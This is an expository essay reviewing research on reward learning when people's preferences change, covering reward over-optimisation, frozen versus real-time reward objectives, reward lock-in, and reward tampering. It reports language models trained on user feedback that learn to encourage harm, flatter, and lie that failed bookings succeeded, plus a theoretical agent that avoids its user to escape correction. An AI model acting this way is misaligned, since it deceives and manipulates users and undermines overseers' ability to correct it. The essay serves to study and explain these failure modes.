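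When Baldo and colleagues trained a counselling model, the reward model's score kept rising over 200 training steps, while results on MindEval, a benchmark of mental health support conversations, peaked at 3.69 and ended at 3.37. The share of replies beginning with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60%. In a separate run on creative writing, almost every story eventually contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. Nobody's preferences changed during these runs, so preference drift can't explain the decline. MindEval only estimates quality, and the counselling data and reward model are private, so the counselling result is hard for outsiders to check.

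They also tried two remedies. Training on conversations with a simulated patient, with up to four replies from the model in each, produced the same rise and fall. Retraining the reward model on about 15,000 more comparisons that targeted the bad habits had the same result, because the policy found mostly different ones to exploit. Baldo and colleagues had more success with a second language model that looked for new bad habits during training and wrote penalties for them. The MindEval score ended at 3.80 with these penalties. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), repeatedly retraining the reward model on new human feedback slows over-optimisation, but helps less with each round.

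*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that some mistakes in a reward are harmless, such as a constant added to every score. But a constant can matter when the system can affect the number of steps. If every reply in a conversation earns an undeserved extra point, the system can collect more points by prolonging the conversation. Developers can discourage this directly by penalising length, as *Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake* (2026) does when it trains a model to interview simulated patients and penalises interviews that run beyond 30 turns.

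Reward errors do the most damage when they affect the highest-scoring outputs. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) finds that a reward which ranks only the best tenth of responses correctly, and misgrades the rest, comes close to ideal performance under moderate optimisation. Drift can be harmful for a similar reason. In the meal example, early Alice ranks healthy food first and later Alice ranks it last, so the better the assistant becomes at pleasing early Alice, the worse the year goes by her evaluations at the time. An assistant that picks dinners at random averages 0 over the year under both the initial and the real-time reward. One that orders healthy food 80% of the time averages 31.2 under the initial reward and −7.2 under the real-time reward, and one that always orders it averages 52 and −12.

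Each of the two problems can also make the other worse. A year later Alice may be in situations that her early answers didn't cover, such as a new job or a new diagnosis, and R̂ may then poorly predict even what early Alice would have said about them. New users are more likely to still be learning what they want when the whole product is unfamiliar. *After Talking with 1,000 Personas* (2026), a study of assistants that offer help unprompted, warns that the data that developers now collect from users may reflect exploration more than stable preferences.

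### Which training methods optimise the initial reward

A system can optimise a frozen reward function without optimising the initial reward. Suppose Alice rates every dinner during the year, and the developers record the week of each rating. A single fitted function can assign a healthy dinner 1 up to week 20 and −1 afterwards. If the developers freeze this function, a system that maximises its total for another user like Alice will still pursue the real-time reward, because each rating reflected Alice's preferences that week. To get the initial reward, the developers would need Alice to score dinners for all 52 weeks using her initial preferences.

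Carroll and colleagues generalise this point. They argue that a reward model learns the evaluations of whatever cognitive state people are in when they give feedback, if three assumptions hold:

- The system's description of the situation contains enough information to work out the cognitive state of the person giving feedback.
- Different people in the same situation and cognitive state change in the same way.
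- Training covers the situations and cognitive states that the system will meet in use, and the fitted reward is accurate across them.

The timing of the feedback determines which objective a training method most resembles. Two other objectives are the final-reward objective, which scores every step as the person would at the end, and the myopic objective, which counts only the next step, scored as the person would now.

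| Training method | Whose evaluation the reward reflects | Most similar objective |
|---|---|---|
| Learn what the user wants at the start, then train on long simulated conversations | The user before the conversations | Initial reward |
| Infer a reward from demonstrations, then optimise it over a long horizon | The demonstrator, if demonstrating doesn't change her | Initial reward |
| Collect the user's rating of each reply during the conversation, then maximise the total | The user at each turn | Real-time reward |
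| Collect one rating of the whole conversation when it ends | The user at the end | Final reward |
| Ordinary RLHF for language models | A paid annotator who has read the reply | Final or myopic reward |

Carroll and colleagues offer these matches informally, and the assumptions rarely hold fully. When they don't, the fitted reward is probably a mixture, like the one fitted to Alice's pooled answers, and may not match anyone's initial preferences.

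Ordinary RLHF resembles the initial-reward method in that developers usually freeze the reward model before optimising against it. It differs in that the annotators who compare replies are usually not the people who will use the system, and training maximises the score of one reply at a time. The table gives two objectives for RLHF because the match depends on what counts as a step. If a step is a token (a word or part of a word), the reply is a sequence of steps, and the annotator judges all of them after reading the last. This resembles the final-reward objective, provided that annotators start each comparison in the same frame of mind. If a step is a whole reply, training is myopic because it optimises only one step ahead. A chatbot trained this way can hold a long conversation, but its training does not account for how the second reply affects the tenth.

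Developers also rely less on preference models than they used to. Baldo and colleagues note that reinforcement learning for language models now mostly uses rewards that a program can verify, such as those for correct answers in mathematics. Preference models remain useful for tasks that a program can't easily check, such as counselling and creative writing. Preferences on these tasks are also more likely to differ between people and to change.

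Carroll and colleagues list the 2023 system of Hong and colleagues among those that resemble the initial-reward objective, though the resemblance is loose. Each invented persona is fixed, but the reward is success at the task, and the revision step makes the simulated person's final mood match that reward. The reward is therefore closer to a judgment made at the end of the conversation than to preferences stated at the start.

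More recent training on simulated users comes closer to the initial-reward objective in some respects. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, give the simulated user a goal at the start, such as writing a particular article. They score each reply by simulating how the conversation might continue and measuring how well the whole conversation serves that goal, as well as how efficient and engaging it is. In a study of 201 people writing documents, the resulting assistant increased satisfaction by 17.6% and reduced the time they spent by 10.4%. The simulated user's goal never changes, as the objective requires, but the developers choose it and it covers only one task. A fixed task is common in this kind of training. *Not Every User Says It All* (2026) describes benchmarks for tool-using agents in which the simulated user has the full task from the start.

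Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Personalized Multi-Turn Dialogue with Curiosity Reward*, train assistants for teaching and fitness advice that learn about the user as they talk. The assistant updates its estimate of the user's type after each response, and the method assumes that this type stays fixed throughout the conversation. That assumption is much safer for a single conversation than for a year. If the method ran for a year, the assistant would treat a real change of mind as new evidence about a type that Alice had belonged to all along. Suppose there are two types, one choosing healthy food 80% of the time and the other 20%. After 20 weeks of typical choices by early Alice, the assistant would need about 20 weeks of typical choices by later Alice before it considered the two types equally likely.

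Other systems get their rewards in ways that make the match harder to judge. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) trains assistants to maximise the average rating across the turns of a simulated conversation. If the simulated user can change and gives a rating at each turn, the objective is closer to the real-time reward. *World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation* (2026) uses recorded users. Its model summarises a person's history, such as their past book reviews, and predicts their response to a new item. The predicted response serves as a personal reward. If developers stop updating the history, this reward describes the person as they were when the record ended.

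None of these systems learns a reward from one person's early preferences and then optimises for it over months of that person's life, though the necessary parts exist separately. Shenfeld and colleagues learn a personal reward from a few answers but use it to tailor single replies, while Wu and colleagues optimise whole conversations for a task goal. The horizons are far shorter than a year. Wu and colleagues compared looking one, two and three turns ahead and generally got better results from looking further, which gives developers a reason to extend the horizon. *Long-term Measurements* (2026) notes that a fixed goal and user profile may suit a single session, but that people's higher-level goals can change considerably over months.

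## Why a fixed reward is expected to remove the incentive to influence people

The main argument for fixing the reward is that a system can then no longer increase its total reward by making the person it serves easier to please. In the example of Alice's four evenings of dinners, only the real-time-reward objective favoured talking her out of her worries.

### Bob and the conspiracy theories

Carroll and colleagues illustrate the problem using the example of Bob, who has two possible cognitive states, natural and influenced. At each step, an AI system can show him conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them puts him in the influenced state for the next step, and doing nothing puts him in the natural state. Nothing else in his situation changes, so each score depends only on what the system does and whether natural or influenced Bob is scoring.

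| | System does nothing | System shows conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Bob's score | 10 | −100 |
| Influenced Bob's score | −100 | 100 |

Natural Bob never wants to see this material and influenced Bob always does, even if the first were to become a conspiracy theorist and the second were to stop being one.

Suppose Bob starts in the natural state. If the system does nothing for H steps, he stays natural and the total reward is 10H. If it shows him conspiracy theories at every step, the real-time reward is −100 for the first step, which natural Bob scores, and 100 for each later step, which influenced Bob scores. The total is −100 + 100(H − 1) = 100H − 200. Under the initial reward, natural Bob scores every step, so the total for the same actions is −100H.

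| Horizon | Always do nothing, either objective | Always show conspiracy theories, real-time reward | Always show conspiracy theories, initial reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 | −100 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 | −200 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 | −300 |
| 10 | 100 | 800 | −1,000 |

From a horizon of three steps, the real-time objective favours turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist. It also favours starting immediately, since each step of delay earns 10 points instead of 100, and never stopping, since influenced Bob gives inaction −100. The initial-reward objective favours inaction at every horizon, because each showing costs 110 points compared with doing nothing. (Had the developers learned the reward from influenced Bob, the same objective would favour showing him conspiracy theories at every step.)

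A horizon of one or two steps would also have protected Bob, but in cases like his the problem returns at longer horizons. Carroll and colleagues prove this for settings with two reward functions, where a particular action moves the person permanently from the first to the second. If the best long-run average reward after the change is higher than the best without it, every policy that is optimal under the real-time objective causes the change, provided the horizon is long enough. The system loses reward once by influencing the person and gains reward at every later step, so a gain of 1 point per step would eventually outweigh a loss of 1,000.

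### What training on live feedback does

Recommender systems trained with reinforcement learning are close to the real-time objective, because they count clicks and other engagement as they happen. Some chatbot developers are also interested in training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which are free to collect. The theory predicts what the best possible policy would do under such an objective, but training might never find that policy, particularly if it starts from a model that already behaves well.

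Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested this with simulated users. They started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model with safety training. Other language models played the users and rated its replies. After each round of conversations, the researchers trained the model towards the best-rated ones and away from the worst-rated ones, then collected new conversations with the updated model. They wrote prompts to produce 128,000 opening situations of four kinds:

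- In therapy conversations, the user describes a temptation, such as taking drugs.
- In booking conversations, the user wants a ticket, but the chatbot's booking tool fails. The user can't see the failure.
- In advice conversations, the user is unsure whether to try something harmful for the first time, such as smoking.
- In political conversations, the user's question about a divisive topic reveals an opinion.

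The original model behaved well except in some of the advice conversations. Within a few rounds of training, it was encouraging drug use, violence and theft, and telling users that failed bookings had gone through. It left out the drawbacks of harmful choices and agreed with political views, however extreme. The researchers found the same pattern in Gemma-2 models of up to 27 billion parameters.

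In these runs, all the users gave feedback that could reward harmful replies. This is unrealistic for therapy, where many people would rather hear a difficult truth, so Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy experiment with only 2% of users responding well to harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise these users from their background descriptions and gave harmful encouragement only to them, while treating everyone else appropriately. It did this even when the descriptions didn't say the users were gullible.

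Of the four kinds of conversation, the advice conversations are the best evidence about influence because they are the most like Bob's case. They last two turns, and a simulated user who takes the harmful action enjoys it and may rate the rest of the conversation more highly. The model can therefore improve its later ratings by changing what the user does after the first turn, and it learned to do so. However, Williams and colleagues describe this set-up as unrealistic. The therapy conversations are weaker evidence because they last only one turn, and the model mostly panders to a wish the user already has. Freezing the reward would not fix that, because early ratings from such a user would favour the same replies, as Charlie's did.

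A lie about a booking changes what the user believes. Whether a frozen reward would discourage that lie depends on how the developers learned the reward. The people who gave the original ratings would presumably have rated the lie poorly if they could see that the booking tool had failed, but they too might have rewarded it if they saw only the conversation.

The users were all simulated, and the researchers chose prompts that made some of them reward harm, so the experiments don't measure how often real people would. They do show that an ordinary training method can find harmful replies that users reward, even when very few users do. They don't show influence growing with the horizon, as it does in Bob's example. When Williams and colleagues tried horizons of up to ten steps, training became unstable and harmful behaviour did not increase much. They attribute this to the training method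 and expect better methods to make manipulation more effective. They also cite two earlier studies, by Carroll and co-authors in 2022 and by Kasirzadeh and Evans in 2023, as showing that incentives to influence users also emerge in recommender systems.

Attempts to remove the harm while keeping the live feedback had mixed results. Mixing in standard safety data did little to reduce harm in the therapy conversations, even when it made up 75% of the training data. Using a second language model to remove harmful conversations before training often helped. It stopped the chatbot from lying about bookings, but the chatbot then learned to talk users out of booking, for instance by raising doubts about the weather at their destination. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often failed to detect any change in the trained models. These results strengthen the case for changing what the system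 maximises, so that influencing users no longer increases its reward.

### Scoring the future with the present reward function

The most careful argument for fixing the reward comes from research on a related problem, in which an agent can alter its own reward function. For example, a robot might hack the program that computes its reward. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt and Hutter (2019) doubt that encryption or isolation would stop a sufficiently capable agent, and instead look for objectives under which it would gain nothing by tampering.

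They use causal influence diagrams, in which arrows show what affects what. If a chain of arrows runs from one of the agent's actions through some event to its reward, the agent may have an incentive to influence that event. Write Aₜ for the action at step t, Sₜ for the state of the world, Θₜ for the reward function installed at that step, and Rₜ for the reward. An ordinary agent's first action can affect its next reward through two chains:

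- A₁ → S₂ → R₂. The agent changes the world, and the new state earns more reward.
- A₁ → Θ₂ → R₂. The agent changes its reward function, and the new function gives more reward to the same state.

Designers want the agent to use only the first chain. Everitt and Hutter credit a way of removing the second to Jürgen Schmidhuber, who proposed it in 2007 for programs that can rewrite their own code. They call it current-reward-function optimisation. At each step k, the agent evaluates all future states with the reward function it has now:

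ordinary objective: Σ R(Sₜ; Θₜ)

current-reward-function objective: Σ R(Sₜ; Θₖ)

Both sums run over the future steps and differ only in a subscript, as with the real-time and initial-reward objectives. In the diagram, an arrow from Θ₁ to R₂ replaces the one from Θ₂ to R₂. The agent can't affect Θ₁ because it was already in place when the agent chose its first action.

A current-reward-function agent is similar but not identical to an agent with a frozen reward. If someone replaces its reward function, it adopts the new one and plans again, so it resembles an assistant that relearns Alice's preferences every week.

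### Agents that consider later changes and agents that ignore them

A current-reward-function agent may undo its own work because its reward function can change. It might spend several steps gathering rocks, then remove them when a new reward function favours diamonds. Everitt and Hutter call this time-inconsistency (TI) and distinguish two kinds of agent. A TI-considering agent takes into account that its later actions will serve whatever reward function it has by then. A TI-ignoring agent plans as if its present reward function will govern all its later actions. These terms come from a 2021 version of the paper. The 2019 version uses "TI-aware" and "TI-unaware", and related earlier papers use "corruption aware" and "corruption unaware".

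Everitt and Hutter compare the agents in a small grid world, where an agent can push rocks and diamonds into a goal area. Two settings, each +1 or −1, determine the reward for every rock and diamond there. The designers want diamonds, but the settings initially reward rocks by mistake. The agent can flip either setting by standing on a particular tile. If it visits the user's tile, the user corrects both settings.

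| Agent | Optimal behaviour |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | Makes both settings +1, then gathers rocks and diamonds |
| TI-considering | Avoids the user and the settings, and gathers rocks |
| TI-ignoring | Leaves the settings alone, lets the user correct them, and gathers diamonds |

The TI-considering agent avoids the user because a corrected agent would stop gathering rocks. Its present reward function scores the final state, but its later reward function determines the action that produces that state, so the agent still has an indirect reason to care about the later function (A₁ → Θ₂ → A₂ → S₃ → R₃). The TI-ignoring agent has no such reason, and no reason to seek correction either. The user corrects it only because its shortest route crosses the user's tile.

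Suppose an assistant relearns Alice's reward each week during the year of meals, in which her tastes reverse after week 20. By early Alice's scores, the year totals −12 if the assistant switches to fast food when she does, and 52 if her tastes never change. In week 1, a TI-considering assistant can therefore gain 64 points by preventing the change, perhaps by constantly reminding her of her diagnosis. A TI-ignoring assistant plans on 52 healthy dinners whatever happens to her tastes, so it has no incentive to prevent the change.

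Permanently freezing the reward also removes the assistant's incentive to prevent the change, because the assistant really will order 52 healthy dinners. But if the developers might later replace the frozen reward, a TI-considering assistant would have a reason to stop them.

Developers may not know which kind of agent they have built. Everitt and Hutter suggest, drawing on other analyses, that the kind of agent can depend on the learning algorithm. Q-learning, which values each action as if the best available actions will follow it, may naturally ignore later changes, while some versions of SARSA, which uses the actions the agent actually takes next, may consider them.

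### When the changing reward function belongs to a person

Everitt and Hutter conclude that a TI-ignoring agent has no reason to influence its later reward functions. This conclusion depends on two assumptions that are reasonable for a setting inside a program but much less reasonable for a person's mind.

The first assumption is that the reward function is private, meaning that it affects the world only through the agent's own actions. Alice's preferences aren't private in this sense, because she acts on them herself. If she loses interest in her health, she may leave the assistant's salad in the fridge and go out for a hamburger. Early Alice would score that evening badly, so an assistant that optimises early Alice's reward has a reason to keep later Alice worried about her health. Freezing the reward removes the direct effect of her later state of mind on the score, but the assistant can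 still raise the score by influencing her state of mind, because that affects what she eats.

Bob's example leaves out the longer chain because his cognitive state affects only how he scores the system's actions. He doesn't search for conspiracy theories himself, argue with his family about them or cancel his subscription. This makes the example unusually favourable to the frozen reward.

A chatbot with a frozen reward model can still have an incentive to influence its user. Suppose the model gives high scores to conversations in which the user sounds pleased. The scoring rule can't change, but the user's messages are part of what it scores, so the chatbot can get higher scores by changing how the user feels. A fixed reward function also does not solve a related problem that Everitt and Hutter treat separately, in which the agent feeds the function misleading information, for example by putting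 a picture in front of its camera.

The second assumption is that the reward depends only on the state of the world, and not on which reward functions the person has later. People often care what sort of person they will become. Early Alice might want to remain someone who looks after her health, apart from any wish about what she eats. If the developers' reward model captures this, the assistant has a direct incentive to control her future preferences, and freezing the model makes that incentive permanent. She might welcome this, since it is what she wanted at the start. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that the reward functions in the DR-MDP score only states and actions, so they can't express such a wish directly.

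### Influence as a side effect

A system may change someone's preferences even when it gains nothing from the change. Suppose early Alice scores lentil soup above every other dinner, so her assistant orders it every night. By summer she may be unable to stand it after eating it so often, even though the assistant gains nothing from her disgust.

Researchers disagree about whether to call this an incentive. Carroll and colleagues use a broad definition, which compares how a person develops with and without the system. A policy influences the person if it changes the probability of any sequence of cognitive states (θ₀, θ₁, …) from what it would be under the inaction policy, which does nothing at every step. An objective creates an influence incentive if every policy that is optimal under it influences the person.

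A separate 2021 paper by Everitt and others gives a narrower definition, the instrumental control incentive. As Carroll and colleagues explain it, an agent has this incentive if it could get a different total reward from the optimal policy's by also setting the person's cognitive states independently. The definition identifies cases in which changing the person is a means to reward.

With a horizon of three steps, the best real-time total for Bob is 100. If the system could also set his state directly, it could earn 10 by doing nothing at the first step, then make him influenced without the initial penalty and show him conspiracy theories twice, for a total of 210. The real-time objective therefore creates an instrumental control incentive. Under natural Bob's initial reward, the best total is 30 whatever state the system puts him in, so there is no such incentive.

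The two definitions give different results when influence is accidental. Carroll and colleagues imagine an objective that rewards only the randomness of the system's choices. If such a system served Bob, its optimal policy would be to choose its action by tossing a coin at every step. After the first step, Bob would be in the influenced state about half the time, whereas he would never be in it if the system did nothing. This counts as an influence incentive because the only optimal policy changes him, but not as an instrumental control incentive, because the system would earn no more reward if it could choose his state.

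Those who focus on the narrower kind of incentive do so because a system that gains from changing people will tend to find effective ways to do it, whereas a system that changes them by accident has no such tendency and may do less harm. In 2022, Farquhar and co-authors formalised this expectation as a condition called stability. Roughly, a setting is stable if the changes a system causes without an incentive to do so are fairly harmless. According to Carroll and colleagues, the simulated recommender in that work suggests that many real settings don't meet the condition, which also seems hard to check in practice. If stability fails, removing the direct incentive may not protect people enough.

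The broader definition also has drawbacks. Doing nothing is hard to define for a recommender, which has to show its users something. In one example, Carroll and colleagues treat ordinary news as the default but admit that this choice is somewhat arbitrary. The definition also counts good influence, such as a tutor's, along with manipulation. And under this definition, an incentive exists only if every optimal policy influences the person. If even one optimal policy doesn't, there is no incentive, even if training produces a different optimal policy that does.

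When Bob starts in the natural state, the frozen reward avoids both kinds of incentive, but it avoids the broader kind only because the best policy is to do nothing. People use an AI system because they expect it to do better than doing nothing. Once the system acts, a reward that creates no direct incentive to change people can still favour actions that change them.

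## How a fixed reward can still influence people

Carroll and colleagues argue that a fixed reward can still give a system reason to influence people. In their examples, optimising a fixed reward leads the system to keep one person's initial preferences from changing and to push another person away from his.

### Reward lock-in

The frozen reward protected Bob from conspiracy theories because the developers learned it while he was in his natural state. If they learned it from influenced Bob instead, he would give 100 points to each showing of conspiracy theories and −100 to each step of inaction, which would return him to his natural state.

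| What the system does for three steps | Influenced Bob's total (the initial reward) | Natural Bob's total | Real-time total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always show conspiracy theories | 300 | −300 | 300 |
| Do nothing | −300 | 30 | −100 + 10 + 10 = −80 |

The initial-reward objective now favours showing Bob conspiracy theories at every step, and he never returns to his natural state while the system does so. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. It counts as influence under their definition even though Bob's preferences stay the same, because they would have changed if the system had done nothing. They also define an incentive for influence *towards* a particular cognitive state, which exists when that state is the most likely final state under any optimal policy but not under inaction. For Bob, that is the state he started in.

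In the basic model, Bob can't recover while the system keeps showing him this material. Carroll and colleagues also consider a small chance that he returns to his natural state on his own. Suppose the chance is 10% after each showing. Over 100 steps, Bob would then spend about ten in his natural state, wanting the system to stop. The system would continue at each of those steps, because it still goes by the scores of influenced Bob, who gives every showing 100 points. By the next step, Bob would probably be influenced again.

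The real-time objective would be only slightly better for natural Bob. As before, it favours influencing him when at least three steps remain and leaving him alone when fewer do, whereas the frozen reward favours showing him conspiracy theories even at the last step.

The system would earn the same 100 points per step if the material had no effect on Bob, so his lock-in is a by-product of giving influenced Bob what he asked for. Under the narrower definition of an incentive, which requires that changing the person be a means to reward, the system has no incentive to keep him influenced, but he remains a conspiracy theorist. A shorter horizon wouldn't help him, because even a system that considers only the next step would choose 100 points over −100. Asking him again might not help either, since he would give the same scores for as long as he stayed influenced.

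Lock-in means keeping a person's preferences from changing, which is different from ignoring a change that has happened. In the year-of-meals example, Alice's tastes reversed after week 20 whatever her assistant did. The assistant overrode her later preferences, but it didn't cause her to keep the earlier ones.

Some people would welcome being locked in. In another of Carroll and colleagues' examples, Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone. An AI personal trainer can nudge her to work out, which energises her, or do nothing, which leaves her tired. She doesn't want to be nudged when she is tired, but once energised, she wants the trainer to nudge her even at times when she is tired and would object. The scores are the same as Bob's, with nudging in place of conspiracy theories.

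Under the initial-reward method, the trainer's behaviour depends on which day the developers happen to learn Diana's reward. If she is energetic that day, the trainer will nudge her at every step and keep her energetic, but if she is tired, it will leave her on the couch. Many people would prefer the trainer that nudges her, although Diana may have good reasons for wanting to be left alone.

### Lock-in of a person and of a society

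Carroll and colleagues adapted the term "reward lock-in" from "value lock-in", which the philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill, among others, have discussed as a danger of advanced AI. Value lock-in concerns the values of an entire society, while in reward lock-in a system keeps one person in a particular cognitive state for as long as they interact. The two could overlap if most people used such systems for much of their lives, but Carroll and colleagues treat that possibility as out of scope.

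A society's beliefs could also become fixed without a frozen reward. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) describes a feedback loop in which language models learn people's beliefs from data, reinforce those beliefs in the text they generate, and then learn from data that contains the reinforced beliefs. The hypothesis is that this loop will eventually lead a population to converge on false beliefs. The evidence is a set of experiments in which language models simulate the members of a population, and an analysis of real usage that found sudden, lasting drops in diversity after the release of new GPT versions. The drops are consistent with the loop, but other things can change with a new release, including who uses the model and for what.

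This feedback loop depends on repeated updates, while Bob is locked in by a reward that never updates. The two can also affect diversity differently. If a million people each had an assistant that held them to their own early preferences, every one of them would be locked in, but the population would stay as varied as it was at the start. The feedback loop makes people more alike, which may require many of them to abandon their original opinions. A drop in diversity is therefore poor evidence that systems are holding individuals to their own earlier preferences.

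### Influence away from the initial preferences

A fixed reward can also favour changing a person into someone who no longer has the preferences it represents. Carroll and colleagues illustrate this with the "writer's curse", adapted from Derek Parfit's 1984 book *Reasons and Persons*. Their character, also called Derek, has one great ambition, to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. He isn't pursuing it, but his AI assistant could motivate him to. If he becomes a poet, he will dislike the life.

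In Carroll and colleagues' example, Derek gives −10 to each step of his life as an unhappy poet. To complete the example with illustrative numbers, suppose that ambitious Derek gives 10 to each step as a poet, and that both versions of Derek give 0 to each step of his present life. The assistant spends one step persuading him, then keeps him writing for ten steps.

| What the assistant does for 11 steps | Total under the initial reward | Total under the real-time reward |
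|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Persuade Derek, then keep encouraging him | 0 + 10 × 10 = 100 | 0 − 10 × 10 = −100 |

The initial-reward objective favours making Derek a poet and encouraging him to remain one for the whole horizon. That creates an incentive to influence him towards the unhappy state, because he would have stayed ambitious if the assistant had done nothing. The assistant doesn't benefit from his unhappiness, and would earn just as much reward if Derek could write poetry and enjoy it. But in this example, the way of life that ambitious Derek scores most highly also changes him.

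The reward learned from Derek has to come from before the change for this to happen. If the developers learned it from unhappy Derek, the best policy would be to leave him alone. (One of Carroll and colleagues' tables lists encouragement as optimal whatever state Derek starts in, but this contradicts the same table's entry for unhappy Derek's own reward function.)

Carroll and colleagues label this outcome undesirable, but they stress that such labels are their own judgements and that readers may disagree. Derek wanted to be a poet even if it made him unhappy, so he could hardly complain on the first day that his assistant had misunderstood him. Under the real-time objective, the assistant would spare him the unhappiness, but he would never attempt what he most wanted to do.

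Most people's ambitions probably come with more conditions than Derek's. Someone who says she wants to be a doctor usually means that she wants this provided she doesn't come to hate it. If the developers only ask her to choose between descriptions of the two careers, the fitted reward may include the ambition but not the condition. An assistant that optimised this reward could do to her what Derek's assistant does to him, and she would have a much stronger case than Derek for saying that it had misjudged what she wanted.

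Carroll and colleagues also give a more everyday example, in which a recommender can show a user either ordinary news or clickbait. A new user finds clickbait tempting, so a reward learned from that user scores it above news. But clickbait disillusions people about the quality of the recommendations, and a disillusioned user prefers news. Under the initial reward, the best policy is to show clickbait at every step, even after the user is disillusioned. The real-time objective does better here if the horizon is longer than one step. Disillusioning the user lowers later scores, so the best policy shows news until the last step, then switches to clickbait because there are no later scores to lower.

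In these two examples, the change in the person is a by-product, like Alice's disgust with lentil soup. A system can also earn its reward by changing the person. Carroll and colleagues describe a man who drinks one unit of water a day and wants to drink two. He always drinks one unit less than he aims for, and he scores his current situation at −1 per day. The AI system can make him more anxious about dehydration, which raises his target to three or four units.

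When his target is three units, he drinks two. By his original standards this is perfect, so the initial reward for each such day is 0. But he now wants three units and worries about his health, so he scores the same day at −5. Over ten days, doing nothing would total −10 under both objectives, while frightening him totals 0 under the initial reward and −50 under the real-time reward, so the initial-reward objective favours frightening him.

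His original reward function counts how much he drinks but gives no weight to an anxiety he didn't have when the developers learned the function. The system also has an incentive in the narrower sense, because it gets him to drink more by raising his target. Everitt and Hutter's argument doesn't cover him because he acts on his preferences himself, as Alice does when she goes out for a hamburger. Carroll and colleagues admit that the example is somewhat implausible, but similar situations are fairly common. A person can want a result that they would reach only by becoming more anxious, stricter with themselves or more competitive than they would like to be.

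### Unbounded dissatisfaction

Nothing limits how much the later person may dislike what the frozen reward favours. Suppose Derek the poet scores each step at −c instead of −10. After n steps as a poet, the totals are

initial reward: 10n

real-time reward: −cn

Only the second total contains c. However large c becomes, the first total stays the same, and so does the policy that maximises it.

| Poet Derek's score per step | Initial reward over ten steps as a poet | Real-time reward over the same steps | Best policy under the initial reward |
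|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | 100 | −100 | Keep him a poet |
| −100 | 100 | −1,000 | Keep him a poet |
| −1,000 | 100 | −10,000 | Keep him a poet |

Carroll and colleagues conclude that optimising the initial reward can be arbitrarily bad from the perspective of the real-time reward.

The real-time objective can also sacrifice one self to another, but in a short problem it gives the losing self some weight. Suppose that in Bob's original example, natural Bob scores each showing −c instead of −100, and the horizon is ten steps. Constant showing then earns −c + 9 × 100 = 900 − c, while doing nothing earns 100, so the real-time objective favours leaving Bob alone if c is greater than 800. A longer horizon would raise this threshold, because Bob's dislike counts only at the first step. The initial-reward objective, by contrast, does not count poet Derek's dislike at any horizon.

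"Arbitrarily bad" holds only if scores can be any size. If developers limit every score to between −10 and 10, the two totals can differ by at most 20 per step. Derek's gap in the first row is already 20 per step, so his case is the worst that the scale allows. The total gap would still grow with the horizon.

In any case, a learned reward might not show how unhappy Derek was, because comparisons mainly measure how consistently someone chooses. A poet who mildly prefers another job and one who is desperate to quit could get similar scores.

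The real-time total is a questionable measure because the rewards of different selves may not be in the same unit, but Carroll and colleagues still think it matters if a system makes someone constantly dissatisfied for the sake of a goal they have given up. I agree, and the objection doesn't depend on the total. At every step after the first, Derek would rather not be a poet, and his assistant's objective gives that preference no weight.

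### A kitchen in which trying something changes the person

Carroll and colleagues offer a more concrete example of lock-in, in a version of the video game Overcooked. A person and a robot cook soup together. Somebody has to put three onions in a pot, and somebody has to fetch a plate and deliver the finished soup. Each soup adds 25 points to the score. The person also cares which job they do, and a number θ between 0 and 1 describes their preference:

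R_θ = change in score + θ × [person delivers an onion] + (1 − θ) × [person delivers a plate]

Each bracket equals 1 when the event happens and 0 otherwise. At θ = 0 the person enjoys only delivering plates, and at θ = 1 only delivering onions.

Doing a job makes the person like it more. When they deliver an onion, θ moves halfway towards 1, to (1 + θ)/2. When they deliver a plate, θ moves halfway towards 0, to θ/2. The robot can influence θ by standing in the way of the onions or the plates. The person will then usually do the other job, because they also care about the score.

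Suppose the person starts at θ = 0. While wandering around the kitchen, they notice that they could easily drop an onion into a pot, which would help the score. If they do, θ jumps to 1/2, and they may want to spend more of their time on onions. The person's initial reward gives no points for onions beyond their effect on the score. Carroll and colleagues therefore argue that a robot optimising that reward would stop the person from delivering the onion to the pot.

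They make this argument in words and report no computed policy for the kitchen. To check the argument against the formula, the following table gives the reward for one soup, assuming the robot does the other job and θ stays fixed until the soup is done.

| θ | Person delivers three onions | Person delivers the plate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | 26 |
| 1/4 | 25.75 | 25.75 |
| 1/2 | 26.5 | 25.5 |
| 1 | 28 | 25 |

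The argument is right that a single onion is enough to change which job the person prefers, because they prefer onions once θ is above 1/4. The robot also has an incentive to prevent the change, because under the original preferences a soup is worth 26 points if the person delivers the plate and 25 if they deliver the onions.

But the motive to block the person is weak, since blocking gains only 1 point per soup and the soup itself is worth 25. Suppose the pair have time for N more soups, and the person would deliver onions for all of them after trying one. Letting this happen earns 25N under the initial reward. If blocking the person means the pair make d fewer soups, blocking earns 26(N − d), which is more than 25N only if N is greater than 26d. Blocking therefore earns more if the pair lose no soups by it, but if they lose even one, it earns more only when there is time for more than 26.

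The robot could also accept the onion and then block the onion supply until the person has delivered two plates, an option Carroll and colleagues don't discuss. The first plate would take θ from 1/2 to 1/4, where the person is indifferent, and the second would take it to 1/8, where they prefer plates again. If the onion helps the pair finish an extra soup, this may well beat blocking the first onion. The stated rewards therefore support the claim that the robot has an incentive to keep or restore the person's preference for plates, but they don't show that blocking the first onion is the best policy. The best policy depends on the layout of the kitchen, the time remaining and how the person plans, and would have to be computed.

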